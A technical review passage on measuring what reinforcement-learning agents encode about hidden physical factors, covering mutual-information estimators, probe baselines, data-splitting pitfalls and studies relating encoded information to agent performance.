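*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* tested seven estimators on data with a known MI and found that none was best on every test. For variables with one to three dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than critics, especially at high MI, and took less time and memory. KSG did best with $k=1$, below the 2 to 4 that Kraskov and colleagues recommend, perhaps because many of the tests had an MI close to KSG's ceiling.

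More data only partly corrected the critics' errors. On pairs of single numbers, MINE's average error was between 1.9 and 2.5 nats with 100 samples, depending on the width of the critic, and still about 1.4 to 1.5 with 10,000. InfoNCE's fell from about 3 to 1.1. These averages include true values of up to 10 nats, where the critics' estimates levelled off regardless of sample size. At low MI, 500 samples were enough for good accuracy.

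High MI is hard to estimate partly for numerical reasons. For a Gaussian activation and factor with correlation $r$, an error of 0.0001 in $r$ changes the MI by 0.005 nats if $r$ is 0.99, but by 0.05 nats if $r$ is 0.999. Single-precision arithmetic can barely distinguish a correlation of $1-10^{-6}$ from 1, yet the MI at that correlation is only 6.6 nats, near the level at which the estimates stopped rising.

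The benchmark's tests on image features are closer to the case of a coarse factor, such as a mass that is either light or heavy. Each test used pairs of images that shared only their category, and estimated the MI between the features a trained network computed from each image. The true MI ranged from 0 to 2.3 nats. With 16 features per image, KSG was within 0.01 nats of the true value and MINE within 0.02. With 512 features, MINE was within 0.05 nats, and KSG took too long to run. On the raw pixels of handwritten digits, MINE's errors were 0.24 to 0.40 nats whenever the true MI was above zero. A trained agent's layer is probably more like the features than the pixels, so we can reasonably hope for errors of a few hundredths of a nat for coarse factors.

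Newer methods are designed to combine low variance with low bias. Ryu and colleagues' InfoNCE-anchor adds a "none of these" option to InfoNCE, which the critic has to choose when all the candidates in a batch belong to other representations. The extra option sets the constant that InfoNCE leaves arbitrary in the scores, so the average score over true pairs estimates the MI directly and the $\ln K$ cap no longer applies. With one candidate and an even chance of "none", the method reduces to the ordinary true-versus-shuffled classifier. InfoNCE-anchor gave the most accurate estimates in their tests, although, like other averages of scores, it isn't a guaranteed bound.

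In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained one network on 625,000 synthetic data sets to take in a whole set of pairs and output the MI, so there is no need to train a new critic for each data set. In tests with 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions, the network needed on average about half as many samples as the next best method to give reliable estimates. It also outputs uncertainty intervals, which were more reliable than those from bootstrapping, the usual method of re-estimating on random resamples of the data.

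MIST has two drawbacks for studying agents. Most layers have more than 32 units, so a researcher would have to compress them first. MIST was also trained to minimise squared error, so when data are scarce, the error-minimising output is the average MI of the training data sets that could have produced similar data. MIST would therefore tend to underestimate the difference between two agents with few recorded episodes.

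### Estimating the bias from the data

Abdelaleem and colleagues' protocol works with any critic-based estimator and can also report that it has failed:

1. Split the pairs into training and test pairs. Train the critic, and stop at the point where the estimate on the test pairs is highest.
2. Report the estimate on the training pairs at that point.
3. Repeat with a larger critic until the estimate stops rising.
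4. Divide the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and repeat the estimate on every part.
5. Plot the average estimate against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, extend it to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data. If they curve too much, report that no reliable estimate is possible.

Reporting the training estimate goes against normal practice. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the test estimate is usually too low, and that stopping training when it peaks prevents most memorisation. This argument assumes that the critic is close to optimal, so it is weakest when the critic is poor.

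The extrapolated estimates are accurate where the assumption holds. With 256 pairs of 500-dimensional vectors and a true MI of 4 bits, the estimate was almost exactly right. On 16,384 pairs of noisy digit images with a true MI of about 3.3 bits, it was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. For recordings of an agent, each part should again contain whole episodes.

An audit in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) shows what can happen without such precautions. Tai studied large networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's action, and used MINE to estimate the MI between the actions a network chose from normal images and from slightly altered ones. With 200 samples for each of 48 combinations of task, alteration and random seed, every estimate was between −0.14 and −1.19 nats, although MI cannot be negative.

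When Tai increased the sample for one combination, the estimate went from −0.34 at 200 samples to −0.08 at 1,000 and −0.13 at 2,000, while KSG remained at about −0.8 to −0.9. Tai concludes that the true value there is probably close to zero. But Tai's main results come from a histogram method, which gave 0.88 to 1.53 nats across the same 48 combinations. That method sorted 200 samples into 256 cells for each dimension of the action. Histogram estimates with so few samples per cell are usually too high, even with the correction Tai applied, so the positive values are weak evidence that the MI was well above zero.

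### When the ranking survives

Biased estimates still rank agents correctly if they increase with the true MI along the same curve for every agent. *DEMI* tested something close to this by estimating the MI between an image and a copy with only its top rows visible. The true MI can't fall as more rows are shown. Most estimators behaved well, but SMILE without clipping did not. InfoNCE did best, despite its cap.

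Tai's audit gives a more extreme example. MINE estimated the mutual information between a network's actions and an expert's at 0.02 to 0.38 nats, while the histogram method's estimates were 2.68 to 9.04 nats, or 24 to 130 times higher. Both methods ranked the four groups of tasks in the same order, which is encouraging, but two random orderings of four items would match one time in 24.

Agents can fall on different curves for several reasons, most obviously because the researcher treats them differently. In the InfoNCE table, an agent with 8 nats evaluated on batches of 128 gets an estimate of at most 4.81, while one with 6 nats evaluated on batches of 1,024 can get 5.67, so the less informed agent looks better. The same can happen if one agent finishes its episodes faster and so provides more of them.

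Layer width has a similar effect. In Tai's tests on Gaussian variables with 7 dimensions, MINE's median error was 16% with 20,000 samples. In another set of tests, where the true MI grew with the number of dimensions, the error reached 93% at 256 dimensions. An underestimate that large would reduce 20 nats to 1.4, so an agent with a wide layer could score below an agent whose narrow layer contains much less information.

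Estimates can also differ between layers of equal width if the layers spread the information over different numbers of dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues kept the true MI at 4 bits and the vectors at 500 dimensions, and varied the number of underlying dimensions the two vectors shared. With 10 shared dimensions, the estimate approached 4 bits. With 100, it captured only part of the information even with about 100,000 pairs, and with 500 it stayed far below the true value. The number of samples needed to detect any information grows roughly with the square of the number of shared dimensions, divided by the MI. This is mainly a problem for tests that give the critic many factors at once, because a single factor such as mass can share only a few dimensions with a layer.

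The shape of the activations' distribution can affect the estimate, although MI doesn't depend on it. In the 2026 benchmark, an estimator based on diffusion models recovered about 100 of 128 nats from 64-dimensional Gaussian variables. When the researchers stretched each variable to make it uniform, which leaves the MI unchanged, the same estimator recovered only 50. An agent whose units saturate at −1 and 1 could therefore score differently from one whose units don't, even if both encode the same information.

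### Checks before comparing two agents

Most of these problems are cheap to test for once the recordings exist:

1. Use the same number of episodes, critic design, training time and evaluation batch for every agent. If the layers differ in width, project them to the same width, and repeat with several random projections.
2. Train several critics per agent from different random starting weights, and report the median and the spread. In Tai's tests with 7 dimensions, the median error fell from 49% to 16% as the sample grew from 500 to 20,000, but the mean barely moved, from 60% to 57%, because a few runs failed badly.
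3. Shuffle the masses between episodes and repeat the whole procedure, including training. The result should be close to zero for every agent.
4. Compare each estimate with the factor's entropy, with $\ln N$ and, for InfoNCE, with $\ln K$. If two agents are both close to one of these ceilings, the method can't rank them.
5. If the factor has the same distribution in both agents' data, compare the cross-entropies of two equally well-trained probes. The unknown entropy $H(F)$ cancels when one Barber-Agakov bound is subtracted from the other.

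A researcher can also test the estimator on each agent's real activations, using artificial labels whose true MI with the activations is known. The researcher computes a random weighted sum of the activations, labels the half of the episodes with the highest values "heavy" and the rest "light", then flips 10% of the labels at random. The true MI is 0.53 bits for any set of activations, because only the random flips are unpredictable. Basing the labels on the product of two such sums makes the relationship harder to detect but leaves the MI the same. If the estimator returns 0.50 bits for one agent and 0.30 for the other, a gap of 0.2 bits between their scores on the real mass is no evidence that either agent encodes more about mass.

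## What a score reflects besides what the agent has learned

Even if an estimator passes all these checks and correctly measures 0.5 bits of information about the ball's mass in an agent's activations, training may have taught the agent nothing about mass. The network might have carried just as much information before training, or heavy balls might mostly have started on the left, so that the activations encode only position. These problems affect mutual information estimates, critic accuracy and probe scores alike. A better estimator can't solve them, so the researcher has to make extra comparisons or collect the data differently.

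### What an untrained network passes on

Like the untrained recurrent networks described earlier, an image network with random weights can pass on much of its input. This helps explain why untrained networks, with an average F1 of 0.38, beat trained PPO agents on the Atari games. Always guessing the most common value scored 0.11. Anand and colleagues also found that scores varied widely by kind of factor. Untrained networks scored 0.44 on clocks, game scores and other displays, where guessing scored 0.05. On the positions of small objects such as balls, they scored only 0.13, barely above the 0.10 for guessing. An F1 of 0.4 would therefore be much more impressive for a ball's position than for a clock.

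Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, found an even closer match between trained and untrained encoders on recordings of a real robot arm. They trained world models that received camera images, the arm's pose and readings from a force sensor. A probe predicted the current force with an $R^2$ of 0.88 from the trained encoder and 0.91 from the same encoder before training, so the high score came from the input. When the model was trained to predict only its own future representations, and not future force, the score fell to −0.16. Training did help with predicting the force 0.4 seconds later, which the input doesn't contain. The untrained model scored 0.38 and the best trained model 0.47.

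Running the same test on a copy of the network with its initial weights helps show how much of the score comes from training. A powerful probe can hide the difference between the two networks. *RigidBench* (2026) found that a randomly initialised video-generation model scored above chance because the input already contained spatial structure. A nonlinear probe extracted enough of this structure to narrow the gap between the random and trained versions, so the effect of training was clearest with a linear probe. Both networks may contain the same number of bits of information about the factor, so the comparison mostly measures how much easier the factor has become to decode.

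A second baseline is a probe on the raw input. In the Sokoban experiments, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compared probes on the agent's memory with probes on the observed board. The memory probes were far better at predicting where the agent would later push boxes. Expanding a probe's input from one square to a three-by-three patch helped considerably on the raw board but hardly at all on the memory. This suggests the agent had already gathered the relevant information at each square.

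For the ball's mass, the raw input can be either the current image or the full history of images and actions. The current image provides a baseline, since it contains all that a network without memory could know about the mass. The full history sets an upper limit on how many bits of information about the mass the network's memory can hold. A simple probe may still predict the mass better from the memory than from the history if the network has already done the hard part of the calculation.

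### Bits and entropy

If a ball is equally likely to be on any of 100 squares, its position has 6.6 bits of entropy, and its mass, light or heavy, has 1 bit. An agent that knows only which quarter of the floor the ball is in has 2 bits about position, twice as many as it could ever have about mass. Dividing by the factor's entropy corrects for this:

$$\frac{I(Z;F)}{H(F)}$$

Dividing the mutual information by a variable's entropy gives the share of the uncertainty about that variable that the representation removes. In this example, the share is 0.30 for position and 1 for a perfectly encoded mass. It also makes it easier to interpret the results for the T-Maze agents that carried more bits about useless variables than about the maze.

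The division doesn't work directly for continuous factors, whose entropy depends on the unit. A mass drawn uniformly between 1 and 1.5 kilograms has an entropy of −1 bit when measured in kilograms and about 9 bits when measured in grams. A researcher can instead sort the masses into, say, ten equally likely ranges, or use $R^2$.

Factors with little entropy have a different problem, which is that guessing works well. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) trained probes to predict in which of four quadrants a contact took place. Guessing at random would be right 25% of the time, but always choosing the most common quadrant was right 40.1% of the time. Allchin corrects for this by reporting

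$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}$$

where "majority" is the accuracy of always choosing the most common value. A probe that was right 45% of the time about the quadrant would have a recovery of only 0.08. Anand and colleagues took a simpler precaution and left out variables with very low entropy.

Entropy can also affect what a network learns. In Boxing, the contrastive method CPC captured the clock but missed the boxers. A network trained to predict the next frame pixel by pixel did the reverse, scoring 0.27 on the clock and about 0.5 on the boxers' horizontal positions. Anand and colleagues conclude that contrastive methods favour high-entropy factors and pixel prediction favours large objects. A critic that distinguishes true pairs from shuffled ones is also doing a contrastive task, so it may rely on the clock and miss the other factors.

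### Pooling all the factors

In SEGAR, Hjelm and colleagues gave the critic all the factors at once. In the earlier example with 100 squares, encoding the mass as well as the position raised the best critic accuracy by only 0.0025. Even with perfect critics, detecting a difference this small at two standard errors takes about 4,800 independent test pairs per agent. If the critic receives only the mass, encoding it raises the best accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75, and about 30 pairs are enough. With several objects at continuous positions, the best accuracy on the full set of factors would be even closer to 1, so encoding the mass could raise it even less.

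Scoring each factor separately solves this. A researcher who wants the pooled total can also split it up. Write $P$ for position and $M$ for mass:

$$I(Z;P,M) = I(Z;P) + I(Z;M \mid P)$$

The last term is conditional mutual information, $H(M \mid P) - H(M \mid P,Z)$. It measures how much information the representation adds about the mass when the position is already known. In the example it is $7.6 - 6.6 = 1$ bit. In practice, subtracting one large estimate from another leaves the errors of both in the result, so it is usually better to measure the information about the mass directly.

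### Factors that stand in for each other

Scoring mass by itself can still mislead if mass is correlated with something visible. Suppose 90% of heavy balls start on the left and 90% of light balls start on the right. An agent that encodes only the starting side then has 0.53 bits of information about mass, but the conditional MI given the side is zero.

The best remedy is to draw the mass independently of everything else in the test episodes. But if the factors were also correlated in training, the agent may have merged them into one feature. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) trained agents on control tasks in which an object's colour was strongly correlated with properties that affect its motion. In one task, carts with long poles usually had one colour and carts with short poles another.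 They then reversed the correlation. Before any further training, agents that had been trained to keep the conditional MI between their features low earned on average 77% more reward than agents trained with the same algorithm without that objective. This is indirect evidence that the latter agents had mixed colour with physical properties.

Drawing factors independently doesn't guarantee that they stay independent, because the agent's behaviour creates correlations. Dunion and colleagues point out that as an agent learns to reach its goal, it will be near the goal more often. Similarly, light balls will usually have travelled further than heavy ones after the same push.

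A researcher who can't remove a correlation can use a critic to estimate the conditional MI by shuffling masses only among time steps with similar ball positions, as described for MINE. Dunion and colleagues use nearest neighbours to find the samples to shuffle. For the ball, the neighbours should come from other episodes, and the critic must receive the position as well as the activations and the mass. The neighbours also have to be close, or the critic can detect the shuffled combinations from position alone. This shuffling changes the maximum score too. In the example, 90% of the balls on the left side of the floor are heavy, so a perfect encoding of mass scores 0.59 instead of 0.75.

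Conditioning on the wrong variable can make an agent look better informed than it is. Suppose a push has strength $J$ of 1 or 2 and a ball has mass $m$ of 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely, and the agent's memory keeps only the resulting speed, $J/m$. A speed of 0.5 means the ball is heavy, a speed of 2 means it is light, and a speed of 1 could be either, so the memory holds 0.5 bits of information about mass. Given the strength of the push, the speed determines the mass exactly, so the conditional MI is 1 bit. The extra half bit comes from knowing the strength of the push, which the agent has forgotten.

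### The policy chooses the data

Two agents that play differently produce different test data, which can change the score even when there is no difference in training. Anand and colleagues tested untrained networks on Atari frames from a random player and from a trained PPO agent. In Breakout, the F1 score was 0.51 on the random player's frames and 0.34 on the PPO agent's. In Boxing, the score was higher on the PPO agent's frames, at 0.30 compared with 0.19.

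Allchin measured how much this inflated trained agents' scores. On the agents' own episodes, a probe recovered less than half of the possible improvement over guessing for 106 of 153 randomly generated automata. When Allchin fed the same frozen networks sequences from random play, that number rose to 112, because ten automata fell below half and four rose above it. On a counter with five states, average recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the problem was mostly that they visited some states much more often than others.

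Hjelm and colleagues scored each SEGAR agent on states that its own policy visited, so differences between the agents' scores could come from how they behaved as well as from what they encoded. A researcher can compare agents fairly by recording one set of episodes and replaying the same images and actions through every network.

Testing agents on a common set of episodes also has a drawback. An agent that always pushes gently has no experience of fast balls, so its activations may be uninformative about them even if they encode everything it normally encounters. It makes sense to report scores on both the common episodes, which are better for comparing how much agents encode, and each agent's own episodes, which are better for testing what it encodes while acting.

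### Recognising the episode

Splitting the data by episode matters even for factors that, unlike the ball's mass, change from step to step. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) describes an early version of a test in which frames from the same episode appeared in both the training and the test data. The probe's $R^2$ for velocity was about 0.86, purely because neighbouring frames are similar. The researchers corrected this by assigning each whole episode to either the training or the test data.

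Training on the first half of each episode and testing on the second half is not enough to prevent an inflated score. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three ways of splitting data for a network that separates an image into surface colour and lighting. Accuracy, measured in decibels, was 17.65 with randomly chosen frames, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 on entirely new scenes. Splitting by time removed only about a quarter of the inflation because characters, materials and lights stayed the same throughout a scene, as a ball's mass does throughout an episode.

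Factors that stay constant within an episode also reduce the amount of evidence. A researcher who tests on 100 episodes of 500 steps has 50,000 pairs but only 100 masses. If a probe does no better than chance, the standard error of its accuracy could be as large as 0.05. Treating the pairs as independent would give 0.002, which would make an accuracy of 0.55 look like overwhelming evidence when chance could easily produce it.

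### Factors that the data don't reveal

A score may be low only because the agent's observations did not contain enough information to recover the factor. For example, if mass and friction are both hidden in SEGAR, an agent watching a ball glide can infer only their ratio. A ball with mass 1 and friction 0.2 slows exactly like one with mass 2 and friction 0.4. An agent that has only watched balls glide should be scored on the ratio, not the mass.

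Tan and colleagues built an environment, PokeWorld, to measure what can be recovered. A robot finger pushes an object across a flat arena. The object's mass, drag and contact stiffness change from episode to episode and don't affect its appearance. Each leaves a different trace:

- Mass determines how much a given push changes the object's velocity.
- Drag determines how fast a gliding object slows down. Its speed falls as $e^{-\gamma t}$, where $\gamma$ is the drag, whatever its mass.
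- Stiffness determines how high and how short the peak in force is when the finger hits the object. It hardly changes the object's motion.

The researchers trained a recurrent network (a GRU) to estimate each factor directly from 16 time steps of recorded data. They then trained world models and fitted linear probes to their representations. The table gives $R^2$ on new episodes, using only the stretches when the finger touched the object. The figures for mass and stiffness refer to their logarithms.

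| Source of the estimate | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU on object's path in the images, plus actions | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| GRU on the same, plus finger motion and touch | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| GRU with the object's true motion instead of the images | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| World model that receives only images | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| World model that also receives finger motion and touch | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
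| World model that receives and predicts finger motion and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Two of the world models score about zero on stiffness, for different reasons. One receives only images, which contain almost no information about stiffness, since the GRU couldn't recover it from them. The other also receives touch, which contains plenty, but the probe can't recover stiffness from the model's representation. Training this second model to also predict touch raised its score to 0.50. A model that predicted touch without receiving it reached 0.43, so the prediction target mattered more than the input.

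The score also depends on what happens in the episode. For example, the finger's push hides most of the effect of drag, but when the object glided freely, the GRU recovered drag from the images alone with an $R^2$ of 0.99. If an agent keeps pushing the object throughout the episode, a low score for drag would therefore be weak evidence of what the agent has learned.

The GRU's scores can underestimate how well a factor can be recovered. When Tan and colleagues trained a world model directly on the hidden factors, a linear probe recovered drag with an $R^2$ of 0.46, above the GRU's 0.41. A weaker reference could have been badly misleading, since ridge regression on the same raw data scored only 0.03 for mass and 0.20 for stiffness. Allchin had a similar problem with the barcode automaton, where a network trained directly on the hidden state appeared unable to learn it fully from 10,000 examples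 but learned it perfectly from 104,000. Before concluding that a factor is unrecoverable, a researcher should try a stronger network and more data.

*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* tests where information could be lost by applying the same kinds of probe to the simulator's mechanical state, full-resolution images, the same images after rounding to whole numbers, and sequences of each. It also gives the probe the parameters that define the material, to test whether the probe can do the task at all.

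A low score on a recoverable factor still doesn't prove that the network lacks it. The PokeWorld model in the last row of the table scored only 0.12 on drag, but when the object was gliding, the distance the model predicted it would travel decreased with drag at almost exactly the true rate.

### A protocol for the ball's mass

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the ball-pushing agent encodes mass just before its main push. The following procedure deals with each of these problems:

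1. Make the ball light or heavy with equal probability, independently of its starting place, the goal and the sand.
2. Record 2,000 episodes with one scripted test push each, and stop before the main push. Replay the same images and actions through every agent's network.
3. Keep one memory vector per episode. If a later analysis needs several, give every episode the same total weight, as *MotionMEM* (2026) does in its probes of a robot-control network.
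4. Divide the episodes into five groups and predict the masses in each group with a probe trained on the other four. Give every group the same mix of masses and starting places. *LeHami* (2026) balances its pendulum data in this way by rod length and mass.
5. Train the same kind of probe on the current image, on the memory of an untrained copy of the network, and on the agent's memory with the masses shuffled between episodes.
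6. Train a strong recurrent network on the full history of images and actions to estimate how much anyone could recover.
7. Repeat the test on episodes in which the agent chooses its own pushes, and on several agents trained from different random starting weights.

With the 90% reliable test push from the beginning, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Information about mass |
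|---|---|---|
| Agent's memory, shuffled masses | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Current image | 0.60 | 0.03 bits |
| Untrained network's memory | 0.70 | 0.12 bits |
| Agent's memory | 0.85 | 0.39 bits |
| Full history, strong network | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |

The standard errors are about 0.01, so these differences are not due to chance. The current image reveals little because the ball's starting position varies, so its current position doesn't show how far it has travelled. The agent's memory contains 0.39 of the 0.53 bits that the push revealed, or 73%, so comparing 0.39 with the possible 1 bit would greatly understate the agent's result. The probe also extracts about three times as much information from the agent's memory as from the untrained network's, so training has probably made mass easier to read.

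If the untrained memory also scored 0.85, the agent's score would show that its memory retains the evidence, but not that training contributed. If even the full history scored only 0.55, the researcher would need a more revealing test push before judging any agent. If the agent scored 0.85 on the scripted episodes but 0.55 on its own, and a strong network also did badly on the agent's own histories, then the agent can encode mass but probably doesn't make the pushes that would reveal it.

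## Whether better-informed agents perform and generalise better

An agent can encode the ball's mass clearly and still push badly, because the information helps only if the agent uses it and the task rewards using it. Designers mostly care about performance, meaning the return an agent earns, and the generalisation gap, which is its return on training tasks minus its return on unseen tasks. A small gap isn't always a good sign. An agent that earns 10 on training tasks and 8 on unseen ones has a gap of 2, while an agent that earns 3 on both has no gap, but the first agent earns more on both sets of tasks.

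In the T-Maze, return and mutual information (MI) rose together during training, which is weak evidence that information helps. Hjelm and colleagues looked for a similar link with physical factors, and built the SEGAR simulator partly to find out whether an agent must identify position, velocity, mass and gravity to generalise well.

### SEGAR's tasks and agents

A SEGAR task consists of objects, starting values for their factors, and rules that change those values. One rule slows objects moving over tiles with friction. Under other rules, magnets accelerate charged balls and patches of magma reduce a ball's mass. The researcher creates tasks by choosing a probability distribution for each starting value and drawing from it. The researcher can also change the rules, the reward and which factors the images show.

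A small network converts factor values into images with unrealistic colours and patterns, so a heavy ball looks different from a light one unless the researcher removes mass from the images. Hjelm and colleagues removed it in only one experiment. The other experiments therefore tested whether agents retained visible information more than whether they inferred hidden factors.

SEGAR has three built-in games. In the first, the agent pushes a ball past obstacles to a goal. The second is a form of billiards. In the third, the ball becomes invisible after the first step, and the agent has to work out where it is from how other charged objects move. The experiments used three versions of the first game. "Empty" has only the ball and the goal, "Objects" adds things like magnets, and "Tiles" adds patches of material such as sand. Each version has three difficulty levels, with more entropy in the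 starting values at the harder levels. The ball and the goal generally have fixed places at the easy level but can be anywhere at the hard level.

Hjelm and colleagues trained agents with PPO on different numbers of tasks, choosing one of the tasks at random for each episode. Training lasted until returns levelled off or for a million steps. They then tested the agents on unseen tasks, using 500 in the mutual information experiment.

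### Distance between tasks predicted the gap

Before examining the agents' networks, Hjelm and colleagues tested whether something simpler, the difference between the training and test tasks, predicted the generalisation gap. They measured this difference with the Wasserstein-2 distance. For equal numbers of training and test tasks, each training task is paired with a test task so that the average squared difference between their factor values is as small as possible, and the distance is the square root of that average. For example, if the training tasks have masses of 1 and 3 and the test tasks have masses of 2 and 3, the best pairing matches 1 with 2 and 3 with 3. The average squared difference is 0.5, so the distance is about 0.71.

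Agents had larger gaps when the distance was larger (p = $1.47 \times 10^{-5}$). This correlation was clearest in the Empty version, except on its easiest tasks. With objects or tiles, it was weakly significant at best. The gaps were considerably larger when the test tasks came from a harder level than the training tasks. They still tended to grow with distance when agents moved from medium to hard tasks, but there was no clear trend from easy to medium.

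This correlation could partly reflect the number of training tasks rather than their similarity to the test tasks. Even when training and test tasks come from the same distribution, the distance between two finite samples is above zero and shrinks as the samples grow, so agents with more training tasks had shorter distances. They would probably have had smaller gaps anyway, because memorising many tasks is harder than memorising a few.

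### Critic accuracy did not

Hjelm and colleagues measured what the agents encoded by training a two-layer critic with the Jensen-Shannon objective on the output of each agent's frozen image encoder and the full set of factors. They reported the critic's accuracy instead of a mutual information estimate because mutual information has no upper limit.

Agents did better on training tasks than on test tasks, as expected. Critic accuracy was unrelated to performance. Agents whose encoders retained more information about the factors did not tend to do better or worse than the others.

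In the hidden-mass experiment, Hjelm and colleagues removed the mass of every object from the images and trained agents with and without frame stacking, which in principle lets an agent infer mass from motion. Agents with higher critic accuracy tended to have smaller gaps when the images showed the mass, but larger gaps when it was hidden. The researchers drew no separate conclusion about frame stacking.

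The reversal may be noise. The agents in the main experiment could also see the mass, yet their scores had no relationship with performance, so the reversal is weak evidence that information helps only when it includes the mass.

Hjelm and colleagues also tried two additions to PPO that train the encoder without reward. CURL trains it to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a match, and SPR trains it to predict its own later representations. With SPR, higher critic accuracy seemed to correlate with better performance, but only in training. In testing, agents with either addition did about as well as plain PPO agents. Both methods rely on altering the images, and the researchers suggest that alterations designed for other environments may not suit SEGAR's artificial patterns.

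They warn at the end that "none of the apparent trends are significant", because the Jensen-Shannon estimator has high variance, and they recommend more samples or a better estimator. The warning applies to both the reversal with hidden mass and the results with SPR. But the estimator's variance is probably only part of the problem. Accuracy is much less noisy than an estimate in nats, with a standard error of at most 0.005 for 10,000 independent test pairs. More of the noise may have come from training the critics and from differences between the agents.

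If an experiment includes few agents, failing to find a correlation is also weak evidence that there is none. A researcher needs about 29 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 85 agents for a correlation of 0.3.

Gravity seems to have been the same in every task, and Hjelm and colleagues mention changes to the rules, such as a different gravitational constant, as future work. If gravity was constant, the experiments couldn't answer the question about it. A factor that never changes has zero entropy, so no representation can carry information about it, and an agent can adapt to its one value without identifying it.

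The SEGAR researchers also chose tasks that PPO could learn within their budget, but agents still needed far more training to do reasonably well on the harder ones. They acknowledge that stronger algorithms could substantially change which SEGAR tasks are solvable. The 2025 studies discussed below use other environments, so they can't show whether SEGAR's null result would hold with better agents or a more stable estimator.

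### Inserting a peg into a hole

An earlier study, *Towards Learning Controllable Representations of Physical Systems* (Haninger, Vicente Garcia and Krüger, 2020), found the link that SEGAR did not. In its simulation, a robot with a wrist camera and a force sensor has to put a peg into a hole whose position changes between attempts.

They argue that each representation should correspond to only one true state. If two hole positions produce the same representation, the policy has to respond to both in the same way, even when they require different movements. This is a reason to want high MI between representation and state.

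Haninger and colleagues recorded 7,500 samples with 25 hole positions and trained several encoders on them. All were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress each observation into a short vector, usually of 16 numbers in this study, and to reconstruct the observation from it. A penalty limits how much information the vector can carry. The encoders differed in the strength of this penalty and in extra training objectives, such as predicting the next image or making the vector change smoothly over time. The researchers then trained agents on each encoder's output with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, using ten random seeds each.

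MINE was used to estimate the MI between each encoder's vector and the true state (the robot's position and velocity and the hole's position). Across all the encoders, higher MI correlated with faster learning and better final performance. The encoders were complete before reinforcement learning began, so the agents' success can't have caused the higher MI, a possibility that the T-Maze correlations don't rule out.

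However, most of the variation came from the penalty. Encoders with a penalty of 0.1 had higher MI and led to better agents than those with a penalty of 10. The extra objectives made much less difference to either measure. Because the encoders fall into two clusters, the correlation gives little evidence that small differences in MI predict small differences in performance. The weaker penalty could also have helped the agents in some way that MI doesn't measure.

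The agents received the robot's state as well as the encoder's vector. Any information in the vector about the robot's position was therefore redundant, although it raised the MI estimate. Estimating MI between the vector and the hole's position alone would have better measured what the agents needed from the encoder.

A probe worked about as well as MINE. Haninger and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to predict the true state from the vector, and its error on held-out data also correlated strongly with the agents' performance. MINE's estimates varied so much that its settings had to be chosen carefully. Nearest-neighbour estimates showed many of the same trends but were less reliable for variables with low entropy. The researchers say they would need other environments to judge whether MI or prediction error is the better measure. They measured performance only on this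 task and did not measure a generalisation gap.

### Handling balls by touch

*Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Miller, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated robot hands without vision. The agent receives the angles and velocities of the hand's joints, its own last action, and readings from 17 sensors that detect only whether each part of the hand is touching something. The positions and velocities of the balls it handles are therefore hidden factors.

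In the Bounce task, the hand has to bounce a ball as many times as possible in 10 seconds. In Baoding, it has to rotate two balls around each other in its palm. Miller and colleagues compared plain PPO with four versions that also trained the encoder to do something else, such as reconstruct the touch readings or predict its own representation several steps ahead, which they call forward dynamics.

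They estimated the MI between each agent's representation and the true state of the balls with KSG, using 5,000 samples and $k=4$. The representation had 256 dimensions, so they first reduced it to 13 principal components.

In Baoding, the forward-dynamics agent had nearly three times as much MI as the PPO baseline and clearly outperformed it. It was also the only agent with non-zero MI estimates for individual factors, which were the balls' positions along all three axes. With a larger memory of past data for its prediction task, a forward-dynamics agent averaged 17 rotations in 10 seconds, compared with 5 for plain PPO. But MI didn't determine the full ranking. Agents that reconstructed touch readings had a higher average return than the standard forward-dynamics agents because their results were more consistent, although the best forward-dynamics agent did better than any of them.

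Bounce gave the opposite result. The plain PPO agents had the highest MI but averaged only 69 bounces, compared with 79 for the forward-dynamics agents. Miller and colleagues think the plain agents' repetitive, low-entropy motion inflated their MI estimate.

Low entropy by itself can't raise MI, but a repetitive motion could easily raise a KSG estimate of it. If the hand and ball keep repeating the same cycle, one number, the current point in the cycle, almost determines both the representation and the ball's state. KSG detects such a simple relationship well. When the ball moves in more varied ways, the same amount of information can be spread across many dimensions, and KSG may miss most of it.

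Another result suggests that KSG did miss information. In Bounce, the agents trained to reconstruct their inputs had an estimated MI of zero with the ball's full state. Yet every agent had a positive estimate for one part of that state, the number of steps since the last contact. MI with a whole set of variables can't be lower than MI with one of them, so the estimates of zero must be too low. The estimates for single factors are probably more reliable here. They favour the forward-dynamics agent, which encoded the ball's vertical velocity and was the only one to encode its position along two axes.

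Bounce and Baoding also differ in how much an agent needs to know. Miller and colleagues trained PPO agents without the touch sensors. In Bounce, these agents still earned high returns by moving an outstretched hand up and down regardless of the ball's state, but in Baoding they failed completely. It makes sense that MI tracked performance better in Baoding, where agents couldn't succeed by repeating a fixed movement.

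### Recognising the training level

More information can also be a sign of poor generalisation. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) examined agents trained on a limited number of levels, each a fixed version of a game, in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that recognises its level can memorise what works there. In their example, an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line might learn that three objects on the line mean level 1, and that it should reject the triangle in level 1, a rule that is useless in a new level.

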